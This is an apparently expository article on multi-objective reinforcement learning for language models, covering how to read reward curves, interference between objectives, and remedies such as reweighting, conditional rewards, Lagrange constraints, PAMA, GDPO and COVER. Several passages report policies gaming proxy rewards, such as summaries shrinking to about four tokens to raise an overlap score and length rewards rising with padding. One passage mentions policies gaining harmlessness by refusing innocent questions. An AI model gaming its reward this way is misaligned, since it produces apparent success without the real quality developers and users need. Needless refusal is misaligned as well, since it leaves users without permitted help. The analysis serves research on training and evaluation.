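| 200 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.30 |

In the second half of the run, the total rises by only 0.05 and seems to have levelled off, while B falls by 0.25. Comparing only B's first and last values would understate this loss, because B had reached 0.65 in between.

Each curve should show its starting value and its ceiling. Reward A began 0.6 below its ceiling and rose by 0.5, so it has little left to gain. An objective that starts at its ceiling can't improve. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on several sets of objectives. All the rewards were rule-based except harmlessness, which a toxicity classifier scored. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the harmlessness score was 0.999 both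 before and after training. That flat line doesn't show that training protected safety, because the classifier looks for toxic language and would pass a polite answer to a dangerous request.

A reward curve that starts very low can also overstate how much a model's ability improved. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B had an accuracy of 0.02 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, while the instruction-tuned version had 0.48. The accuracy reward counts only answers inside a special "boxed" marker, so the base model probably lost many points by not using it. If so, much of its steep early rise came from learning to use the marker rather than from better mathematics.

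The most useful extra curve comes from a run trained on one objective alone. It shows how high that objective can go under the same procedure, which matters most for learned rewards because they often have no natural maximum. It also shows how far the objective falls from its peak when no other objective is being trained. In Lu and Jiang's accuracy-only runs, accuracy ended 0.059 below its peak on average, compared with 0.141 in runs with three equally weighted objectives.

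### Saturation, plateaus and falls from a peak

One sign of bias is that an easy reward reaches its ceiling early while a harder one has barely moved or has dipped. By the time the easy reward stops influencing the updates, the policy may write such short answers that it rarely solves hard problems and so has few successes to learn from.

Plateaus are harder to interpret. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.90 in the first 35 steps and then levelled off, so the model seemed to have learned most of what it could. But a plateau can also be temporary. When Lu and Jiang trained the instruction-tuned model to summarise news articles, one reward levelled off at about 0.45, then climbed to 0.74 between steps 90 and 115 and settled near 0.80. Stopping the run at step 80 would have made the limit look much too low. If an objective levels off well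 below the level it reaches when trained alone, competition from the other rewards is a plausible explanation.

A fall from a peak is stronger evidence, since the policy has already shown that it can do better. Lu and Jiang turn this pattern into a criterion for interference. An objective suffers interference if its reward $r$ falls from its peak by enough,

$$r_{\text{peak}} - r_{\text{final}} > \max\big(\text{noise floor},\; 0.15 \times (r_{\max} - r_{\min})\big)$$

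and at least one other objective improves after that peak. The noise floor is the median absolute deviation of the changes between successive evaluations, a measure of how much the reward usually jumps about. The second term is 15% of the range that the objective covered during the run. In the invented run, B covered a range of 0.25, so a fall of more than 0.0375 would count if the noise were small. B fell by 0.25 while A rose, which clearly meets the criterion. On GSM8K, accuracy ended at 0.848, a fall of 0.052 from a peak of 0.90. That is about 6% of its range, so it doesn't count.

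Lu and Jiang applied the criterion to ten training methods on each of three small models, using MATH-500. It flagged 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that suffered. With GRPO, it flagged 21 of 30 runs.

The criterion measures the fall from the peak, so an objective can meet it whether it ends far above or below where it started. Accuracy met it in both ways. With equal weights, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy reward rose from 0.02 to about 0.50 and then fell to 0.36. The instruction-tuned version began at 0.48 and ended between 0.38 and 0.46 under nine of the ten methods, so in those runs the developer would have had higher accuracy by not training.

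Lu and Jiang chose the 15% threshold from the data, because accuracy-only runs lost at most 11% of their range while the runs with three objectives lost 23% to 45%. The gap is clear, but it comes from one model on one dataset. Because the threshold is a share of the range, it also depends on where the model started. The base model's accuracy ranges over about 0.5, so it has to fall by about 0.075 to reach the threshold. The instruction-tuned model's accuracy ranges over 0.2 at most, so a fall of 0.03 is enough.

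The noise floor is also too low for an objective that hardly moves. Suppose an objective never changes and its measured values differ only by independent noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A run of 315 steps with an evaluation every five steps gives 63 values, and the highest will typically lie about $2.3\sigma$ above the average. The noise floor is only about $0.95\sigma$, and 15% of the range is about $0.7\sigma$. A drop from the highest value to the average therefore exceeds both thresholds, and the objective counts as suffering interference as soon as another one improves. This may explain why the criterion flagged a run on the instruction-tuned model in which accuracy fell by 0.04 and the other objectives barely changed. Lu and Jiang themselves call that case nominal. When an objective has first risen a long way, as accuracy did for the base model, the range is large and noise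 is much less likely to trigger the criterion.

Looking only at falls in reward can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a method that never learned look stable, because a reward that never rises has no gains to lose. PAMA, the method behind that nominal case, failed to learn the task on the other two models, so a small fall from its peak would not show that it worked well. PAMA did much better in its inventors' own experiments.

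### PAMA's three experiments

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduced PAMA, which uses the advantages to reset the objectives' weights during training. The paper compared PAMA with a fixed weighted sum and with MGDA-UB, an older method that also adjusts the weights. Each experiment paired a learned reward with a rule-based length reward that gave one point for every 140 characters, up to a cap.

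In their smallest experiment, He and Maghsudi trained GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, to write long, positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the learned reward, and the length reward could vary only between 0.5 and 1.5. They ran each method with eight random seeds. Both of PAMA's training curves ended well above those of the other methods, which made only slow, marginal progress on length.

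GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, was then trained to give long, funny answers to questions. Its curves show the clearest case of imbalance, which occurred with the fixed weighted sum. Length rose about as well as with PAMA, but humour improved only slightly before levelling off. PAMA raised both rewards, while MGDA-UB lowered both.

He and Maghsudi attribute the imbalance to the fixed weights, but a simpler explanation is the scale of the rewards. The experiment capped length at 4,096 characters, so the length reward could reach 29. Two answers that differ by 420 characters differ by three points on length, whereas a humour classifier's scores presumably vary much less. If the weights were roughly equal, length would have dominated the advantage for the reason Ichihara and colleagues give. Dividing each reward by its spread might have fixed much of the problem without changing the weights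 during training. We can't tell from the curves which explanation is right, because they show which reward rose but not how much each one contributed to the updates.

The largest experiment trained LLaMA-2, with 7 billion parameters, to be harmless and to write at length, using a separate reward model to score harmlessness. He and Maghsudi describe PAMA's training curves as stable and strong on both objectives, and the other methods' curves as erratic or stuck. The paper's results on test prompts look different. The table gives them for the two experiments with reported final averages.

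| Model | Reward | Fixed weighted sum | MGDA-UB | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 125M | Sentiment | 1.62 | 1.47 | 2.32 |
| | Length | 1.23 | 1.19 | 1.42 |
| LLaMA-2, 7B | Harmlessness | −0.13 | −0.28 | 0.44 |
| | Length | 5.35 | 9.08 | 3.14 |

For GPT-2, PAMA scores higher than the other two methods on both rewards. For LLaMA-2, it has the best harmlessness score but the lowest length score, which corresponds to answers averaging about 440 characters, against 750 for the fixed weighted sum and 1,270 for MGDA-UB. Across the three policies, answers get shorter as harmlessness improves, so none beats another on both rewards. The paper still presents these results as a success on both objectives. Most people may well prefer PAMA's trade-off, but that would be because they care more about harmlessness than length.

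These curves can't show that the text got better. A length reward increases with every character, including repetition and padding. The second experiment didn't reward answering the question, so a policy could do well on both objectives by telling a long joke. Readers of a film review might want something longer than GPT-2 usually writes, but they would want the extra length to add content, which the reward doesn't measure.

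### A steady average with growing extremes

In *GDPO*'s mathematics run with the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the rule-based reward for staying within 4,000 tokens was easier to earn than the one for correct answers. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the length reward rose almost to its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped. The researchers conclude that the two rewards compete and that the model learns to earn the easier one first. The timing fits this account, as does the fact that before training, 91.5% of the model's responses to problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, were over the limit. A model that suddenly has to finish in half the length will often get the answer wrong. A run trained on correctness alone would show how much of the dip the length reward caused.

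Correctness then recovered, and it recovered further under GDPO. After about 400 steps, it kept rising under GDPO but began to decline under GRPO. The average length reward stayed close to its maximum under both methods, so the problem was not visible in that curve. But the researchers had also recorded the longest response in each batch, which began to grow sharply under GRPO at about the same point and kept shrinking under GDPO.

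Both facts can be true because a few long responses barely change the average. If each step used 512 problems with 16 responses to each, a batch held 8,192 responses. Eighty of them could have reached the 8,000-token training limit, and the average length reward would still have been 0.99. The reward also doesn't reflect how far a response goes over the length limit, since responses of 4,001 and 8,000 tokens both get zero.

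The maximum has the opposite defect, because a single runaway response can set it. The 99th percentile of length would be steadier, as would the share of responses over the limit, plotted on a scale that makes one or two per cent visible. Separating easy prompts from hard ones also helps. After training with GRPO, 1.5% of the model's responses were over the limit on MATH and 10.8% on AIME. With GDPO, the figures were 0.8% and 6.5%. An average over mostly easier problems would have made both methods look almost perfect at keeping responses within the limit.

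### Noise, smoothing and single runs

Two runs that differ only in random seed can produce quite different curves. When Lu and Jiang trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with equal weights, its accuracy peaked at 0.663 on average over three seeds, with a standard deviation of only 0.006. By step 210 the average had fallen to 0.307 and the standard deviation had grown to 0.171. The size of the fall depended heavily on the seed, which a single run would not have shown.

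Most of the curves discussed so far come from single runs, including Lu and Jiang's training curves and PAMA's two larger experiments. In one of Lu and Jiang's single-run comparisons, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the accuracy of COVER, their method for adjusting the weights, falls only 0.04 from its peak. When they tested six settings of COVER on the same model and dataset with three seeds each, the smallest average loss was 0.101. The runs may have differed in length, but the 0.04 figure is probably partly due to luck.

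Averaging across runs can also make sudden improvements look gradual. If five runs jump from 0 to 1 on a format reward at steps 20, 30, 40, 60 and 80 respectively, their mean climbs gradually from step 20 to step 80. For tool calling, *GDPO* plots the median of five runs and a band that covers the middle half of them. This is better, but the band can leave out a run that fails completely. With only five runs, drawing each one as a thin line would avoid the problem.

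Smoothing makes a curve easier to follow but changes its shape. Lu and Jiang plot a centred moving average over five evaluations, so each point is the mean of one evaluation, the two before it and the two after it. As intended, a spike of 0.10 in a single evaluation shrinks to 0.02. But a sudden collapse becomes a slope that starts before the collapse does, because the earlier points include later values. In their summarisation task, one objective lost nearly half its value within ten steps, or two evaluations. A smoothed curve would have made this look like a gradual decline. Plotting the raw values as a pale line behind the smoothed curve shows both the trend and the sudden changes.

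### Training prompts and test prompts

A training curve records rewards on the prompts the policy is learning from, which it may see many times. In *GDPO*'s mathematics runs, 500 steps with 512 problems each would amount to more than six passes through a set of 40,000 problems, so a late rise in reward could partly reflect familiarity with those problems. He and Maghsudi went through their data only once, which makes memorisation less of a concern, but they also plotted rewards on training prompts for the smallest and largest models and used test prompts only for GPT-2 XL.

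*GDPO* also limited responses to 8,000 tokens during training but allowed 32,000 on the benchmarks. A model that needs 10,000 tokens for a hard problem fails in training but may succeed on the benchmark. It can therefore raise its training reward by learning to finish sooner, without learning to solve any problem it couldn't already solve with more tokens. This is one possible reason why GDPO's correctness curve recovered so well while the model's accuracy on AIME ended slightly below its original value.

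Lu and Jiang avoid the first difficulty by plotting only test results, measured every five steps. But their test set has just 100 problems, a fifth of MATH-500, so each problem changes accuracy by 0.01. A developer who uses such a curve to pick the best step of a run also needs fresh prompts to measure how good that policy is, because the highest of many measurements is partly due to luck.

### Units and the horizontal axis

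Plotting several rewards on the same vertical axis invites meaningless comparisons. In He and Maghsudi's LLaMA-2 experiment, PAMA and the fixed weighted sum differ by 0.57 points in harmlessness and 2.2 in length. The length difference is larger only because of the scale chosen for that reward, which is the character count divided by 140. If the reward were the character count itself, the difference would be over 300. Separate panels, each with its own scale, prevent most of these misreadings. Expressing each reward as a share of the gain made by a run trained on that objective alone gives the panels a common unit, but it doesn't show how much each gain is worth.

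The choice of horizontal axis also affects how runs compare. The number of training steps is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved, because the effect of a step depends on the batch size, the learning rate and the number of responses per prompt. KL divergence measures that movement. Suppose one run reaches a reward of 0.8 after 200 steps at a KL divergence of 20, while another reaches 0.8 after 400 steps at a divergence of 5. The first run looks better when reward is plotted against steps, but the second reached the same reward with a quarter of the KL divergence. With a learned reward, the comparison by KL divergence may matter more, because overoptimization, in which the reward model's score rises while quality falls, becomes more likely as the policy moves further.

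Using the same KL penalty in every run, as He and Maghsudi did with LLaMA-2, doesn't keep every policy at the same distance from the starting model, since higher reward can offset the penalty for moving further. When length is an objective, the KL divergence of a whole response is also harder to compare. It sums the changes at every token, so a policy that writes longer answers accumulates more divergence even if each token has changed no more than before. Training steps are still the right axis for seeing when something went wrong, and plotting reward against both steps and KL divergence takes little extra work.

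### A rising curve and a worse response

A rising curve shows only that the measured reward rose, which may not mean the model improved. In Lu and Jiang's summarisation task, the "faithfulness" reward was the share of a summary's wording that matched a reference summary. It rose from 0.155 to 0.794 while the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, which left very little wording that could fail to match. The problem was visible because a second reward, for covering the reference's content, fell from 0.241 to 0.054. A developer who had not included that second reward would have thought the training was succeeding.

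The measured reward can also fall while the behaviour it stands for improves. In the same experiments, a response earned the conciseness reward if it was shorter than the average of all responses so far in training. Before the first step there was no average, so every response scored 1, and the curve could only stay level or fall. On a set of short programming tasks, the reward fell to 0.864 while the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19.

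The conciseness reward compares each run with its own past, so it can even hide a conflict between objectives. On IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, Lu and Jiang combined it with a "helpfulness" reward that rose with the word count up to 150 words. The two rewards should conflict, but one training method ended with 1.000 for helpfulness and 0.959 for conciseness, presumably because its responses were very long at first and then became somewhat shorter while still having at least 150 words. Another method scored 1.000 for conciseness with single-token responses. For their mathematics runs, Lu and Jiang plot the average number of tokens instead of the conciseness reward, so readers can see directly when responses get shorter.

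## Can weights, conditions and constraints restore the balance?

When training neglects an objective, the simplest remedy is to change the reward weights. A developer can also make one reward conditional on another, or set a minimum for an objective and let its weight rise until the policy meets that minimum. Most of the recent tests of these remedies use rule-based rewards and models with at most 8 billion parameters.

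### Lowering the weight of an easy reward

In *GDPO*'s mathematics experiments, the reward for staying within 4,000 tokens was easier to earn than the reward for a correct answer. The researchers tried to correct this in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model by lowering the weight on the length reward. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and trained a separate model for each length weight.

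| Length weight | GRPO: AIME accuracy | GRPO: over the limit | GDPO: AIME accuracy | GDPO: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Halving the weight hardly changed how many responses were too long. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect, and even then at least 95% of responses stayed within the limit. Accuracy under GRPO rose at each step, but the total gain of 3.1 points is equivalent to about one problem. All eight models were less accurate on AIME than the original model, which scored 55.4%.

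The researchers conclude that a policy will maximise a much easier reward almost regardless of its weight, unless the weights differ enough to make up for the gap in difficulty. The way GRPO computes advantages suggests another reason why changing the weight may have little effect. Suppose all four responses to a hard problem are wrong and two are short. With a length weight of $w$, their totals are $w$, $w$, 0 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels $w$, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 whether the weight is 1 or 0.25. The same happens when all four are correct. Under GRPO, the weight therefore matters only for problems that the policy solves some of the time. GDPO applies the weights after normalising each reward, so a lower weight reduces the incentive for short answers on problems that the policy always or never solves, but doesn't remove it.

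### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

The researchers then made the length reward conditional. A conditional reward counts in full when another reward reaches a chosen threshold, and drops to zero when it doesn't. In this experiment, a response earned the length reward only if it was within the limit and also correct. With equal weights, the totals change as follows.

| Response | Ordinary length reward | Conditional length reward |
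|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

A short wrong answer no longer ties with a long correct one. When all responses to a problem are wrong, they all get zero, so the policy no longer learns to give up quickly on hard problems. During training, correctness dipped only slightly at first and then recovered. The next table gives the results at equal weights, with averages over the five mathematics benchmarks.

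| Training | Length reward | AIME accuracy | AIME over the limit | Average accuracy | Average over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| GRPO | Ordinary | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| GRPO | Conditional | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| GDPO | Ordinary | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | Conditional | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.4% | 4.9% |

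With GDPO, the condition raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 points, to slightly above its original level, but the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Most developers would probably accept that increase, since 85.6% of responses were too long before training. With GRPO, the condition was not worthwhile. AIME accuracy rose by 3.1 points, but average accuracy stayed the same and many more responses were too long.

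The condition also gives correctness more influence on the total reward, because a wrong answer now forfeits the length reward as well as the correctness reward. Some of the gain may come from that extra influence, which a developer could also get by raising the weight on correctness. It is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because a length weight of 0.25 in the sweep made correctness count four times as much as length, and GDPO still reached only 54.7% on AIME.

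The researchers also report that the weights work more predictably once the length reward is conditional. This is true for GRPO, whose share of overlong AIME responses rose from 29.2% to 38.3%, 43.8% and 51.2% as the length weight fell from 1 to 0.25. GDPO's share jumped from 12.3% to 31.9% at the first reduction, but the next two raised it only to 32.8%. GDPO's accuracy on AIME was no higher at any of the lower weights than at 1, despite the longer responses.

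Making one reward conditional on another objective works best when a program can check the condition. If the condition depends on a learned helpfulness score, someone has to choose a threshold on a scale with no natural zero, and errors in the score near that threshold switch the second reward on or off. The policy also gets little information about the second objective while it rarely meets the condition.

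### Switching between two reward models

Meta had already used a threshold with learned rewards in 2023. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness, $R_h$, and another for safety, $R_s$, and combined them with a rule:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is a safety prompt or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Safety prompts were those that Meta had tagged as likely to draw an unsafe response. On any other prompt, the safety score counted only if it fell below 0.15. A response with a safety score of 0.16 and a helpfulness score of 0.9 would get 0.9, and if its safety score dropped to 0.14, it would get 0.14. (Meta then rescaled the results before training.)

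This rule prevents one of the failures that Anthropic had seen, where the policy gained harmlessness by refusing innocent questions. On an ordinary prompt, safety beyond the threshold adds nothing to the reward. On a safety prompt, the reward ignores helpfulness, so a thoughtful refusal scores higher than a curt one only if the safety model prefers it. The threshold was also fairly lenient. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of the unsafe ones.

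DeepSeek-R1's training kept the switch between helpfulness and safety but dropped the threshold.

### Raising a weight while a constraint is violated

A developer may find it easier to choose a minimum level for an objective than a weight. The problem then becomes to maximise a primary reward $r_0$ while keeping the average of each other reward $r_k$ at or above a target $c_k$. The usual method gives each constraint a weight called a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda_k$, and adjusts it after every batch. Lu and Jiang use this version:

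$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(c_k - \bar r_k)\big), \qquad A = A_0 + \sum_k \lambda_k A_k$$

Here $\bar r_k$ is the batch average of the constrained reward, $\eta$ is a learning rate, and the advantages are computed separately for each reward.

Suppose that helpfulness is the primary reward, harmlessness must average at least 0.80, $\eta$ is 0.5 and the multiplier starts at zero.

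1. Harmlessness averages 0.60 in the first batch. The gap is 0.20, so the multiplier rises to 0.10.
2. Harmlessness averages 0.70 in the second batch. It has improved but is still too low, so the multiplier rises by another 0.05, to 0.15.

A response with an advantage of +0.1 on helpfulness and −0.8 on harmlessness has a combined advantage of +0.02 when the multiplier is 0.10, so training makes the response slightly more likely. Raising the multiplier to 0.15 changes the combined advantage to −0.02, and training then makes the response less likely. If harmlessness then averaged 0.90, the multiplier would fall back to 0.10.

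Constraints can specify a balance that no fixed weights would select. Policy B, which scores 0.55 on both objectives, is an example. Fixed weights would always favour A (0.90 on helpfulness, 0.30 on harmlessness) or C (the reverse), but B is the most helpful of the three if harmlessness must be at least 0.50. Reaching B with a multiplier is harder, because at any given moment the multiplier is just another weight, favouring A when it is below 1 and C when it is above 1. Training could therefore swing between the two, with the multiplier rising while A violates the constraint and falling once C satisfies it. A real policy changes gradually and may pass near B on the way, but *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025), a doctoral thesis on constrained reinforcement learning, lists oscillation among the common problems of such methods, along with failure to satisfy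 the constraints.

Dai and colleagues brought the method to RLHF in 2023 with *Safe RLHF*. They asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit. Because the limit applies to an average, very safe answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others.

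In a 2024 paper, Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints to limit overoptimization. With a small GPT-2 dialogue model, they looked for the point on each reward beyond which a higher score no longer meant better text. They then used Lagrange multipliers to bring each reward to about that point and hold it there. These points depended on how strongly the rewards were correlated, so a limit measured for one reward alone could be wrong once another was added. Finding the points also requires a better measure of quality than the rewards themselves.

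The multiplier method can leave a constraint unmet. Lu and Jiang tested it on IFEval with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and rule-based rewards. They made instruction following the primary reward and set minimums of 0.70 for "helpfulness", which was based on word count, and 0.85 for conciseness. The policy scored 0.755 on instruction following, compared with 0.693 under equal weights, and it met the helpfulness minimum. But its conciseness score ended at 0.582, far below the minimum.

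One likely reason is that the multiplier changes slowly. With Lu and Jiang's learning rate of 0.01, a gap of 0.27 adds less than 0.003 to it at each step. Another likely reason is that the reward compares each response with the run's own average length, so 85% of responses can't keep passing for long unless responses keep getting shorter. A developer who wants answers under 200 words should constrain the number of words.

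### MOPO and preference pairs

MOPO, a recent constrained method in Agnihotri's thesis, maximises a primary objective while keeping the secondary ones above adjustable thresholds. It learns from preference pairs for each objective, so it doesn't need a reward model to score every new response during training. In each round, a closed-form formula gives the improved policy directly.

Agnihotri tested MOPO on phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, using an assistant task and a task of summarising Reddit posts. The comparison with other methods uses normalised scores from reward models. MOPO's inventor claims in the abstract that it is robust to its settings and can scale to models with billions of parameters. The thresholds still need care, because the constraints have no effect if the thresholds are too low, and no policy can satisfy them all if the thresholds are too high.

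### Weights that follow the progress of training

Dynamic reward weighting changes the training signal without requiring a target. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two versions in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, mainly on Qwen3-8B and MATH-500. They used three rule-based rewards, each either 0 or 1, for accuracy, conciseness and clear step-by-step structure.

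The first version relies on hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores a set of policies dominates. With two objectives it is an area. A checkpoint that scores 0.5 on both dominates a square with an area of 0.25. A later checkpoint with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 adds a strip of $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$. After each step, the method computes this added volume, $\Delta HV$, and multiplies all rewards in the next step by

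$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta HV)$$

A checkpoint that adds nothing gives a factor of 0.5, and one that adds 0.04 gives about 0.56. The factor is meant to reinforce the policy more strongly when it has just extended the Pareto front.

This factor multiplies all the objectives' weights equally, so it leaves their ratio unchanged. With GRPO it should have almost no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor common to the whole group. A KL penalty subtracted from the reward beforehand would be an exception. Still, Lu and colleagues report that with GRPO, accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.850 when the weights favoured accuracy and fell from 0.832 to 0.825 when the weights were equal. Differences of this size may just be noise between runs.

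The second version does change the balance. It computes a separate gradient for each objective, which is the direction in which the model's parameters should move to improve that objective fastest. It then updates the weights:

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i \exp(\eta I_i/\mu)}{\sum_k w_k \exp(\eta I_k/\mu)}, \qquad I_i = \Big\langle \nabla J_i,\; \sum_k \nabla J_k \Big\rangle$$

The score $I_i$ is large when an objective's gradient is large and points the same way as the others. Here $\eta$ is a learning rate and $\mu$ limits how fast the weights move. For two objectives with gradients of (2, 0) and (0, 1), the sum is (2, 1) and the scores are 4 and 1. If $\eta/\mu$ is 0.1, equal weights become 0.57 and 0.43. An objective the policy has already mastered has a small gradient, so it tends to lose weight. In one run, the weight on conciseness soon fell from 0.33 to about 0.2, and most of the difference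 went to accuracy. A reward on a larger scale also has a larger gradient, so this method can worsen an imbalance of scale.

Lu and colleagues compared the gradient-based version with three sets of fixed weights, using GRPO and two other algorithms, REINFORCE and RLOO. For this experiment, they also replaced the constant learning rate with a declining one and effectively switched off the clipping that limits each update. The table gives averages over the checkpoints on each run's Pareto front. For each algorithm, it shows the most accurate fixed-weight run from this experiment and one from the hypervolume experiment, which kept the learning rate constant.

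| Algorithm | Weights | Learning rate | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Fixed | Declining | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| | Gradient-based | Declining | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| | Fixed | Constant | 0.837 | 650 | 0.970 |
| REINFORCE | Fixed | Declining | 0.764 | 1,375 | 0.830 |
| | Gradient-based | Declining | 0.802 | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| | Fixed | Constant | 0.798 | 872 | 0.994 |
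| RLOO | Fixed | Declining | 0.830 | 824 | 0.940 |
| | Gradient-based | Declining | 0.820 | 701 | 0.980 |
| | Fixed | Constant | 0.830 | 565 | 0.967 |

Under the same settings, gradient-based weights gave shorter and clearer answers for every algorithm and better accuracy for one. They also reached the Pareto front an average of 6.1 steps sooner, out of about 70. But fixed weights did about as well, and sometimes clearly better, in the original setup, so much of the apparent benefit may come from compensating for settings that suited fixed weights badly. However, Lu and colleagues ran further tests on tasks including algebra and database programming, with the same constant learning rate for all methods, and report that both versions still achieved better trade-offs.

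The gains were limited on Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shorter answers consistently meant lower accuracy. In a later test with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, Lu and Jiang found almost no benefit from dynamic weights. Over three seeds, final accuracy was 0.361 with dynamic weights and 0.359 with equal ones. Yining Lu led both papers, so a rival's poor implementation is unlikely to explain the weaker result.

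### COVER's weight that can only rise

Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, reacts to an earlier warning sign than a falling reward. An objective should improve at the next small step if responses that score well on it also tend to get high advantages, which means that the covariance between the two is positive. COVER estimates this covariance $c_m$ for each objective $m$ in every batch and raises the objective's weight when the covariance is below a target $c_m^*$. Single batches are noisy, so it uses a moving average:

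$$\bar c_m \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\bar c_m + \tau\, c_m, \qquad \lambda_m \leftarrow \lambda_m \exp\big(\eta_\lambda \max(0,\; c_m^* - \bar c_m)\big)$$

In Lu and Jiang's runs, $\tau$ is 0.1 and $\eta_\lambda$ is 0.05. Suppose the target is 0.40, the moving average is 0.10 and the new batch gives 0.05. The average becomes 0.095, which is 0.305 below the target, and the weight rises by about 1.5%. If the average were above the target, the weight would not change. A weight never falls, although an objective's share of the total falls when other weights rise.

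On MATH-500, Lu and Jiang tried several targets for accuracy with the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model and rule-based rewards. These are averages over three seeds.

| Target for accuracy | Accuracy's final share of the weights | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Conciseness | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
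| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

With a target of 0.40, accuracy ended at 0.435 instead of 0.358, but conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859 and answers became 63% longer. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that this is a different trade-off, not an improvement on every objective. Training on accuracy alone reached 0.535, so COVER recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost by adding the other objectives. The default target of 0.15 didn't help.

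With a target of 0.20 or more, COVER is close to a schedule that steadily increases the weight on accuracy. A reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so its covariance with advantages whose standard deviation is 1 can't exceed 0.5. The covariance is zero on any prompt where every response gets the same score. In practice, the average covariance for accuracy was between 0.05 and 0.16, so it never reached these targets and the weight rose at every step.

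A fixed, higher weight on accuracy might do as well, but Lu and Jiang's appendix compares COVER with fixed weights only on IFEval. The fixed weights in that comparison were the average weights from COVER's runs.

| Weights on IFEval | Helpfulness | Instruction following | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| COVER's averages, held fixed | 0.764 | 0.676 | 0.863 |
| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 |

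Lu and Jiang take this as a sign that the timing of the changes matters. The evidence is weak, because COVER is ahead on two objectives and behind on one, with differences of 0.03 to 0.04 and standard deviations of up to 0.04. Lu and Jiang report no such comparison on MATH-500, where COVER's gain is largest, so that gain could come from the extra weight on accuracy alone. A run with 74% of the weight on accuracy from the start would test this.

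COVER's results elsewhere depend on how quickly an objective declines. On short programming tasks, where the pass rate fell gradually, COVER cut the fall from 0.141 to 0.090, while conciseness dropped from 0.864 to 0.720. It failed on XSum, the news summarisation task, where coverage fell suddenly early on. During that fall, COVER raised coverage's share of the weights only from 33% to 35%. The share eventually reached 68%, but coverage ended at 0.053, compared with 0.054 with equal weights. Once every summary is about four tokens long, there are hardly any better ones for a higher weight to reinforce.

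A low covariance can also mean that an objective has nothing left to gain. In the safety experiment, harmlessness started at its ceiling, yet COVER raised the weight on harmlessness at every step until it reached about 70% of the total. This did no visible harm in that run, but it could leave too little weight for an objective that still needed to improve.

The best target also varies with the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, a target of 0.10 gave a final accuracy of 0.449, compared with 0.299 for equal weights. With the 0.40 target that had worked best on the small model, accuracy at step 210 averaged 0.160, about half the figure for equal weights. A developer who uses COVER therefore has to tune a covariance target instead of a weight.

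### What developers disclose

Published accounts of large models suggest that developers rely heavily on separating tasks. *GDPO* notes that DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, combines rule-based rewards for outcomes with length penalties and a reward for language consistency. On general tasks, according to DeepSeek's own report, a language model scores responses against a rubric written for each prompt. Before this mixed training, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming and search, all from the same base model. It then trained a single model on their outputs, a process called distillation. DeepSeek reports that the combined model performed only slightly worse than the specialists and that further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

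The developers of GLM-4.5 took a similar approach in 2025, training specialists in reasoning, agent tasks and general chat. With distillation, a developer doesn't have to weigh a mathematics reward against a chat reward while training the specialists. The developer still has to decide how much data to take from each specialist, which is another form of weighting. Each specialist also still has to balance objectives that conflict within a single response, such as accuracy and length.

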